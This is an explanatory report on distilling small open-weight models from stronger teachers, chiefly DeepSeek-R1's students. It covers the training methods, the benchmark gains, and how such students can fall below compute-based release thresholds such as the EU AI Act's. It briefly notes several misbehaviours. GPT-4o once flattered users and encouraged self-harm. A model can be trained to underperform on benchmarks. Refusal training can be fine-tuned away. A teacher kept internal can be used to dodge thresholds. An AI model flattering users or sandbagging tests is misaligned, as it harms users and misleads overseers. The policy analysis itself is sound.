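# Small open models distilled from frontier models, and the release thresholds they fall below

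## Training compute, open weights and the problem distillation poses

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is large and expensive to make, while the student is small and cheap to run, and after training the student can do some of what only the teacher could do before. Companies routinely distill their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that this gives them models small enough to run on a user's own device. When others distill a company's model against its terms of use, the Forum calls it adversarial distillation.

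Distillation matters to lawmakers because several rules on AI sort models by the amount of computation used to train them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, along with six much smaller models distilled from it, known as students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company made the students from existing models that anyone could download, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, and trained them further on 800,000 examples, going through the set two or three times. A rule that counts only the computation spent on this further training would treat such a student as a modest model.

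### Parameters, training and open release

A language model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit of a network acts on the next. Current models have billions of them, and a model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion. A training program sets these numbers by showing the model a stretch of text, comparing its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

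Pretraining, the first and usually the heaviest stage, repeats that step over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet prepared for any particular use. Developers train it further in later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own attempts and strengthen whatever led to the better ones.

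The stages after pretraining used to take very little computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1 percent of the pretraining computation in the usual case. The proportion has since risen. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of the same name for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's computation after pretraining.

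Many developers keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put their lag behind the leading closed models at less than a year. One benefit of openness is that researchers outside the companies can study the internals of a near-frontier model.

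Releasing a model's weights also means the developer can't later withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. A hosting site can stop offering a file, which makes the model harder to find, but the copies people have already downloaded remain and keep spreading.

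Safeguards work little better once the weights are released. A filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs is separate software, and whoever runs the model can switch it off. Training the model to refuse harmful requests builds the safeguard into the weights, but further fine-tuning can remove it, and Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make this laborious. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because release is irreversible, every precaution taken beforehand matters more. The paper also reports that in OpenAI's own tests of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of one of the company's frontier closed models.

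### Why rules count operations

Regulators who want to examine models before release need a way to choose which ones. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is a count of operations, not the number performed per second.

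In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The European Union's threshold for the most capable models is 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 53,000 chip-weeks at that speed. Training never runs at full speed, and Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent of the maximum as the normal range. At 40 percent, 10,000 of these chips would take about 13 weeks to reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips for a run of that size would cost $7 million at an optimistic price, excluding staff and experiments.

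The reason for treating this number as a sign of ability is a set of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls in a predictable way as training compute rises. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a simple form of the relation, which they draw from DeepMind's *Chinchilla* paper:

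loss ∝ C^(−0.15), where C is training compute.

To lower the loss by 2 percent, a developer needs about 14.4 percent more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). On the same curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 29 percent. Models that predict better also tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm.

Using compute to judge risk means inferring loss from compute, capability from loss and risk from capability, and each step adds some error. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but ability at a particular task can appear to jump, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. Risk also depends on who uses the model and how well a society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

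They favour it anyway, for good practical reasons. A developer can work out a model's training compute from its design and the amount of data before training begins, whereas a test of capability needs a finished model. The figure is also hard to fake. A developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, without making it any less able, but using less compute with the same training method produces a weaker model. Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the model, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. However, Erben and colleagues point out that a determined developer could split the work between several cloud companies or not report it.

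Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and would base safety measures on the results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees, but adds that compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

A release threshold is a level of compute or capability above which a developer that openly releases a model faces restrictions or loses a legal exemption. An eligibility rule decides whether a given model is below the threshold. Most existing thresholds do not forbid release. The main example, the EU's AI Act, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so carries systemic risk, the Act's term for possible harm on the scale of the whole Union market. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission,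 test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may still publish the weights, but it loses the exemptions that the Act otherwise grants to open-source developers, such as the one from keeping technical documentation for the authorities. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

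For open models, the duty to test probably matters most. A model below the threshold can be released without the risk assessment that the Act requires above it. If the Commission designates the model a few months later, the duties will apply only after copies have spread.

### How distillation breaks the link

Training compute may be a fair guide to capability when models learn without a teacher, but it fails when a student model learns from a stronger model's outputs. A baker might spend ten years and several tonnes of flour developing a reliable sourdough, then write detailed notes that let a competent home baker make nearly the same loaf within a month. Ranking the two by flour used would put the home baker among the beginners. A threshold based on training compute can underestimate a distilled model in the same way, because the student builds on its own pretraining and learns from the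 teacher's outputs. The student may still lag behind the teacher on tasks those outputs don't cover, just as notes on sourdough don't teach pastry.

In terms of models and rules, the problem looks like this:

1. The rule counts the operations that went into training the student.
2. It counts them because, among models that learn from ordinary data, more operations bring more capability.
3. Distillation gives the student capability that came from operations spent on the teacher.
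4. A student can therefore lie below the threshold and have abilities that the threshold is there to catch.

Depending on its wording, a rule may count only the operations used to train the student or also part of the computation behind the training data. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter Qwen student with its base model by measuring the share of problems each solved in at least one of k attempts. For large k, this shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all. The student solved clearly more problems than the base model at every k tested. Reinforcement learning without a teacher did not produce a similar gain for large k, so the student's gain seems to have come from the teacher's reasoning. The comparison covers only one student, whose base model specialises in mathematics, so it is better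 evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Erben and colleagues report that a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a benchmark of school mathematics after fine-tuning on synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model. The fine-tuning used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. They add that small models still seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across different fields.

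The overall compute saving from distillation is less certain. Pistillo and Villalobos report distilled models that match ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, and they suggest that policy assume a saving of up to about tenfold. The larger figure rests on students about ten times smaller than their teachers and on the assumption that compute shrinks in proportion to size. Both authors note that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings, so tenfold is better read as an order-of-magnitude guess.

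Distillation does not fit well with the view that regulators can simply adjust a compute threshold from time to time as better methods get more capability from the same compute. Heim and Koessler make a version of this argument. They hold that compute is hard to circumvent because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, less of it means a weaker model, and they regard better algorithms as gradual progress, not evasion. But distillation changes the training method, and a developer can choose it for a particular model whenever a strong teacher is available. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could deliberately train a teacher above the threshold, keep it off the market, and sell only the student. They concede that this would depend on how thoroughly the authorities check models that stay inside a company.

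*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a large controlled study, found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain compute budget, which depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who can download a strong teacher already meets the second condition. Training the teacher still takes compute, but that compute is counted toward the teacher, not the student.

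That leaves two ways to fix the compute threshold. A teacher-compute rule would add some or all of the teacher's training operations to the student's count. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a blunter version, in which a student takes on the legal duties whenever its teacher was above the threshold. As an alternative, they would lower the threshold about tenfold for distilled models. A student-capability rule would test what the finished student can do, regardless of where its abilities came from. Heim and Koessler already want such tests for models selected by a compute filter, and a student-capability rule would use them to make that selection.

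## How a student model is trained on a teacher's outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one token according to those probabilities. A student can therefore learn from the teacher's probabilities or from its finished text. In each method below, a training program compares the student's predictions with one of the two and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

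### Soft labels

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They worked mostly with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Given a photo of a BMW, a good classifier assigns a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between these two probabilities holds a good deal of information about how the model groups things, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't provide. Researchers call the teacher's full set of probabilities soft labels.

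The last layer of a model produces a raw score for each option, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's normal probabilities, and a higher T flattens them, so that unlikely options get a larger share. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

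| Token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student's logit | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| Vienna | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |

In ordinary training the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Here that is −ln 0.950, or 0.051, for the teacher and the student alike. The student has Sydney and Vienna the wrong way round, and the ordinary loss does not register it. Soft labels do, because the loss compares the whole distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two match:

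D(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i · ln(p_i / q_i), where p is the teacher and q the student.

In the example it is 0.135 at T = 1 and 0.155 at T = 3. Hinton and colleagues use cross-entropy, which differs from it by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so training that lowers one also lowers the other.

They raise the temperature because the useful probabilities are often tiny. In their work on handwritten digits, the teacher might put the chance that a particular 2 is really a 3 at one in a million and the chance that it is a 7 at one in a billion, with the two figures swapped for a different 2. That tells a student which 2s look like 3s, but numbers so small hardly affect the loss at T = 1. A higher temperature enlarges them. It also weakens the resulting adjustments to the weights, roughly in proportion to 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply this part of the loss by T². The complete loss is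 a weighted average:

L = α · T² · D(p at T ‖ q at T) + (1 − α) · (−ln q_correct at T = 1)

In the example, T² × 0.155 is about 1.39, ten times the loss from the same mistake at T = 1. The second term rewards the student for the correct answer, and usually worked best with a much smaller weight than the first. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

A large network made 67 errors on the digit test set and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when Hinton and colleagues also trained it to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training examples. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, but only 14 after they raised a constant that had kept its score for "3" too low. They chose the constant that gave the best test score, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Still, the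 student learned to recognise 3s without seeing any, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits showed how much each image resembled a 3. A student may therefore learn about a subject that was left out of its training examples, though this evidence comes from a small image classifier.

To use soft labels for language, a developer applies the same loss at every position in a text and adds up the results. Kim and Rush (2016) call this word-level distillation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. This requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The teacher and student must also share a vocabulary, because the loss compares their probabilities for each token. Developers usually build their own vocabularies, so soft labels do not carry over directly from one company's model family to another's.

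### Training on the teacher's text

Kim and Rush studied machine translation, where one wrong word can spoil the rest of the sentence. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole translations as well as for single words. For a source sentence x, the ideal loss is

L = −Σ_y p(y | x) · ln q(y | x), summed over every possible translation y.

No computer can add up that many terms, so they kept a single one. Their procedure has three steps:

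1. Train a teacher.
2. Run the teacher on all the training inputs and keep its best-scoring output ŷ for each. They find it with beam search, which extends several promising partial sentences at once.
3. Train the student on these outputs as if they were ordinary text.

The loss reduces to L = −ln q(ŷ | x), the sum of −ln of the student's probability for each successive token of ŷ. This is the normal training loss for a language model, except that the text comes from the teacher. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the method as ordinary distillation over whole sentences with the temperature close to zero, which puts all the probability on the teacher's most likely sentence.

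Kim and Rush found that a teacher's top output accounted for only 1.3 percent of its probability in translation between German and English, and 2.3 percent between Thai and English. The five best outputs together accounted for 2.8 and 3.8 percent. Even so, a student with two layers of 500 units, trained on the teacher's outputs, roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000 units and translated ten times faster. Training on word-level soft labels worked less well between English and German and about equally well between Thai and English.

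Text can stand in for the teacher's probabilities because the average loss over many randomly sampled outputs approaches the ideal loss above. Each sample reveals very little about the distribution, however, so training on text takes more examples than training on soft labels. In the Canberra example, "Sydney" would appear about once in 21 samples and "Vienna" about once in 420, whereas soft labels give both probabilities at once.

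The current form of this method is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer each one with its intermediate steps written out, and trains the student to reproduce the trace followed by the answer. Developers usually discard answers found to be wrong, so the training data is better than the teacher's average output. Kim and Rush tried an early version of this selection by picking the one of the teacher's 35 best translations that was closest to a human translation.

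This method requires only text from the teacher. The student's tokenizer splits that text into the student's own tokens, so the two models can come from different companies. The teacher can also be a closed model that the developer can reach only through a paid service, as is usual in adversarial distillation.

Checking the final answer does not catch traces that reach the right answer through faulty steps, so the student learns those steps. The student also trains only on the teacher's text, not on text it generates itself, which causes a separate problem that on-policy distillation addresses.

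### Why traces teach more than answers

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a mathematics example from its training data. The problem asks for the only whole number n that makes a certain minimum sum a whole number, and the answer is 12. A student model trained on the answer alone would learn to predict "12" without seeing how to get there from the question.

In the trace, the teacher reduces the sum to √(n⁴ + 289), then rechecks the derivation because the result looks too simple. It factors 289 in the two possible ways, rejects one, arrives at n = 12 and checks that √(20,736 + 289) is exactly 145. Mathematics traces in this dataset average about 6,100 tokens. The student is trained to predict each token from the ones before it, so the trace breaks one hard prediction into thousands of smaller ones, most of them easy.

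A student that has learned to write reasoning traces also uses more compute per question. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, averaged 711 output tokens. Counts of training compute do not include this extra compute, because it is used when the model answers questions.

Traces from a reasoning model may also include reasoning that human solutions lack. DeepSeek's researchers argue that people often leave out their doubts and checks when they write solutions. During the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" became common only after about 8,000 training steps.

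Small models had trouble developing such reasoning habits on their own. The company's early attempts to train models of 7 and 16 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone brought no meaningful gain on a competition mathematics test, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model partly succeeded. Together, these results suggest that small models can copy good reasoning more easily than they can discover it. It is plausible that students learn more from reasoning traces than from bare answers, but the best evidence would come from comparing two students trained on the same questions, one with the traces and one without.

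### On-policy distillation

A student trained on fixed texts learns to continue sentences written by the teacher or a person, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can lead it into a kind of text it never saw in training, where it makes more mistakes. Someone who learns to drive only by watching an expert has the same problem, because the expert never showed how to steer back from the edge of the road.

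Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, borrow a remedy from robotics. The student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then processes this answer and computes, at each position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. The training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position, including those after a mistake. The loss is

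L = average, over answers y that the student writes, of (1/N) · Σ_n D(p(· | h_n) ‖ q(· | h_n)),

where N is the number of tokens in y and h_n is the prompt plus everything the student wrote before position n. Researchers often speak of the teacher "grading" each token, but it assigns no marks. It supplies a full set of soft labels for a text that it did not write. Agarwal and colleagues mix this loss with the one on fixed texts, in any proportion, and call the general scheme generalized knowledge distillation.

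The direction of the divergence also matters, because a small student can't match the teacher everywhere. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens 50, 49 and 1 percent. One student spreads its probability almost evenly, at 34, 33 and 33 percent, and another puts 98 percent on the first token and 1 percent on each of the others. The usual divergence, D(p ‖ q), is 0.35 for the even student and 1.57 for the concentrated one. Minimising it therefore favours the even student, which would write the third token a third of the time although the teacher almost never would. The reverse, D(q ‖ p), is 0.89 for the even student and 0.62 for the concentrated one, so minimising it favours the concentrated student. Agarwal and colleagues found that the reverse direction often gave better but less varied text, and that the best choice depended on the task.

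The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 million and 800 million, which is small by current standards. On average across the student sizes, on-policy training improved the original student 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did in summarising, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic reasoning. These multiples compare gains, not final scores.

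On-policy distillation requires more from the teacher than the other methods do. The developer has to run the teacher throughout training on text the student has just written, and obtain its full probabilities each time. The student must also write reasonably well to begin with, or the teacher's probabilities will describe how to continue nonsense. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started with students that had already had supervised fine-tuning. In return, the developer saves the cost of having the teacher write the training texts. The method also combines easily with reinforcement learning, because a reward function can score the same answers that the teacher processes.

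### What a text interface leaves out

A buyer of access to a closed model usually gets only text, which shows the token the model drew at each position but not the probabilities of the others. To get soft labels, the buyer would have to estimate them by sending the same prompt many times. A token with a probability of 10^-6, like the 3 in Hinton's example, would appear at a given position about once in a million answers, and the average example in DeepSeek's dataset has more than 5,000 positions. An interface that also returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens would help with the large values, but not with the small ones that Hinton and colleagues cared about.

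An open-weight teacher removes this obstacle, because anyone who can run the model can read every probability it assigns to any text, including text that a student wrote. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, so soft-label and on-policy distillation from them need only the hardware and a way to handle differences between the teacher's and student's vocabularies. A company that distills its own unreleased model has the same access, and its teacher and student usually share a vocabulary. Interface restrictions can therefore slow down outsiders who want to distill a closed model, but they don't affect its developer.

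### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek trained its small models with the simplest of these methods, supervised fine-tuning on text, and put most of its effort into the teacher. It described the process when it released the models in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version of the work that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025).

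The teacher started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add synthetic data. However, some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model may have indirectly learned from them, though how much is unknown.

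DeepSeek first trained the base model by reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model made 16 attempts. The program scored each attempt for correctness and format, then compared it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct, and the attempts differ only in correctness, each correct one gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

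To fix this, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's answers to several thousand questions and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, rewrote them in a more natural style. The company fine-tuned the base model on these examples and ran another round of reinforcement learning, this time with a reward for staying in one language. The resulting intermediate model wrote most of the large dataset.

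DeepSeek drew several answers to each question from the intermediate model and kept only the correct ones. Where a fixed rule could not judge an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. The company also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from data that DeepSeek had already used for V3. The finished set had 804,745 examples:

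| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The distillation set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.03 percent as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on, and 92 percent of it is mathematics and code. The teacher's outputs therefore mostly trained the students to reason about those two subjects. Any gain in biology or chemistry would have to come largely from applying general reasoning habits to knowledge already in the student's base model.

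DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the dataset, then ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning to produce R1. It also fine-tuned the six smaller models on the same dataset. DeepSeek is inconsistent about which model generated the traces, naming the intermediate model when it describes the dataset but R1 when it describes the students. If the dataset description is right, the students learned from an unfinished version of R1, with some help from DeepSeek-V3. A rule based on teacher compute would have to specify which of these models counts as the teacher.

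Four of the six students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Those with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters used versions specialised in mathematics, and those with 14 and 32 billion used the general versions. The other two started from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek went through the data two or three times in batches of 64 examples, which is about 25,000 to 38,000 updates of the weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, started at 1 × 10^-4 for the smallest student and 2 × 10^-5 for the largest, and fell to a tenth of its starting value by the end.

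DeepSeek released the students without applying reinforcement learning to them. It said it wanted to show what distillation could do by itself. It expected that reinforcement learning could improve the students substantially, but left that step to other researchers. The step is feasible, because DeepSeek had already run reinforcement learning on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen student in a side experiment on language mixing. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, so the released students' test scores are not the limit of what these models can reach.

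## What distilled students gain and what they do not

DeepSeek trained its students mostly on mathematics and code, and they improved most in mathematics. Their science scores also rose, although science made up only about 1 percent of the training tokens. On some broader tests they did worse than ordinary chat models of the time. The size of the measured gains also depends on the base model, the choice of teacher and how testers run the benchmark, and other groups have since examined each of these factors.

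### The scores of the DeepSeek students

DeepSeek used five benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school pupils, and every answer is a whole number. MATH-500 has 500 easier multistep problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so guessing earns about 25 percent. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests, and the Codeforces rating uses the same scale that a contest website uses to rate its human competitors.

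The model card that DeepSeek published with the weights also lists two rival models of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini was the smaller of its reasoning models, and QwQ-32B-Preview was an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Except in the last column, the figures are the percentage of problems a model solved on a single attempt, averaged over many attempts.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
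|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher, 671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1,820 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 44.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 | 1,316 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
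| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |

These scores date from January 2025 and are now out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI compares the 32B student with other models on its page *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, which lists the best score by any model as 96 percent on GPQA Diamond and 100 percent on a set of mock AIME problems.

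At the time, the 32B student beat o1-mini on everything except the Codeforces rating. The 14B student beat o1-mini in mathematics and was within a point of it on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but its Codeforces rating was more than 300 points lower. The Qwen 7B student beat QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME with about a fifth of the parameters, though *DeepSeek-R1* later reported 50.0 percent for the larger model on that test instead of 44.0. The 7B student was behind QwQ on science and code. R1 outperformed all six students, leading the 32B student by 3 points on MATH-500 and by 7 to 9 on AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

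DeepSeek's researchers call it remarkable that a 1.5-billion-parameter model outperformed the best closed models. That holds for mathematics, where they compared it with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which do not reason at length. On LiveCodeBench the student scored about half as much as GPT-4o, and on GPQA Diamond it scored 16 points below GPT-4o and not far above guessing.

Some of the gap between small and large students comes from unreliability. DeepSeek also gave each model 64 attempts at every AIME problem and took the most common answer. The Qwen 7B student rose from 55.5 to 83.3 percent, the same as the 32B student, while GPT-4o rose only from 9.3 to 13.4. The small student could often find the right answer but didn't find it every time. Anyone who runs the model can make up for that by using more computation on each question.

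*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) gives the base models' scores before distillation, which the table omits. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 percent on AIME 2024 and 30.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, while the student made from it scored 50.4 and 49. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 22.5 and 46.7, and its student scored 70.0 and 65.2. At both sizes, distillation added at least 40 points in mathematics and nearly 19 in science. Wani and colleagues, who work at Lenovo, describe the 8B figures as their own runs, but the student's scores are identical to DeepSeek's, so they are not an independent check.

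Other groups have checked DeepSeek's scores for the students. Epoch AI measured the 32B student at 64 percent on GPQA Diamond, close to DeepSeek's 62.1. *Beyond Scaling Law* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported 65.6 percent for the same student on AIME 2024, 7 points below DeepSeek's figure. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) reported 51.3 percent for the Qwen 7B student on AIME 2024, 4 points below DeepSeek's figure, but only 33.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek had reported 49.1. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The mathematics gains therefore hold up well, but the smaller student's science gain may be much smaller than DeepSeek reported.

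The students also did worse on the 2025 AIME, which did not exist when their base models were trained, than on the 2024 exam. The 32B student fell from 65.6 to 53.5 percent in Wu and colleagues' tests, and the 7B student fell from 51.3 to 38.0 percent in Guha and colleagues' tests. R1's score fell less, to between 70 and 75 percent depending on the tester. The 2025 exam may have been harder for small models, or their base models may have been trained on web pages that contained some of the 2024 problems. In either case, the 2025 exam is the safer measure.

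### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek also tried to get the same abilities into a small model without a teacher, by running more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with mathematics, code and science problems. The resulting model solved 47.0 percent of AIME 2024, while the distilled student of the same size solved 72.6 percent. It was also 17 points behind on LiveCodeBench and 7 behind on GPQA Diamond. The gap was small only on MATH-500, where it scored 91.6 and the distilled student scored 94.3.

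*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that small models need enormous computation to learn reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, and may still perform worse than distilled models. Its experiment supports this for one model size and one training recipe. DeepSeek had already done the search that produced good reasoning when it trained R1-Zero, and it trained the student only on the successful results. The comparison shows that distillation takes little compute for a developer who already has a teacher, but it doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

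A smaller experiment shows that reasoning does not depend entirely on a teacher. DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which it chose because the model dates from August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and so could not have picked up reasoning traces from the web. The trained model solved 22.3 percent of AIME 2024 and 18.1 percent of AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student did far better, but it started from a newer base, so only part of that lead is due to the teacher.

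Distillation and reinforcement learning also work in sequence. Two groups started from DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student and continued with reinforcement learning on 57,000 and 119,000 examples. In Guha and colleagues' comparison, the average over 12 benchmarks rose from 42.9 for the original student to 52.9 and 51.6. DeepSeek had predicted such an improvement when it released the students without this step. A test of the released model would have missed this gain of about 10 points.

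### How much data a student needs

In the OpenThoughts project, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to learn what makes good training data for a reasoning student. In each, they changed one step of the process for making the data, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on them and tested it on eight benchmarks. They kept the best option for each step before moving on to the next.

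Questions from a few good sources worked better than a mix of many, and hard questions worked better than randomly selected ones. Asking the teacher for 16 different answers to each question was a useful way to enlarge the dataset. Removing wrong answers, which DeepSeek had done, brought no clear benefit, possibly because a trace with a wrong final answer may still contain mostly sound reasoning.

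The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 are mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, the finished successor to the preview model in the table above. The student, OpenThinker3-7B, compares with its base model and with DeepSeek's student as follows:

| Benchmark | Base model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
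| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (June 2024 to January 2025) | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 24.0 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

DeepSeek trained its student from a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, so the difference between the last two columns is not due to the data alone.

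Guha and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with dataset size between 316 and 31,600 examples. Their figures also allow a rough comparison with a larger dataset. On the eight benchmarks of the main experiments, the base model averages about 31 percent, a student trained on 31,600 code examples from QwQ-32B averages 44, and OpenThinker3, trained on 38 times as many examples from a mixture of subjects, averages 63. However, a dataset's content matters more than its size. When the group trained the same base model on two other public datasets, the one with 1 million examples gave an average of 47.3 over 12 benchmarks and the one with 1.4 million gave 42.1, both well below OpenThinker3's 55.3.

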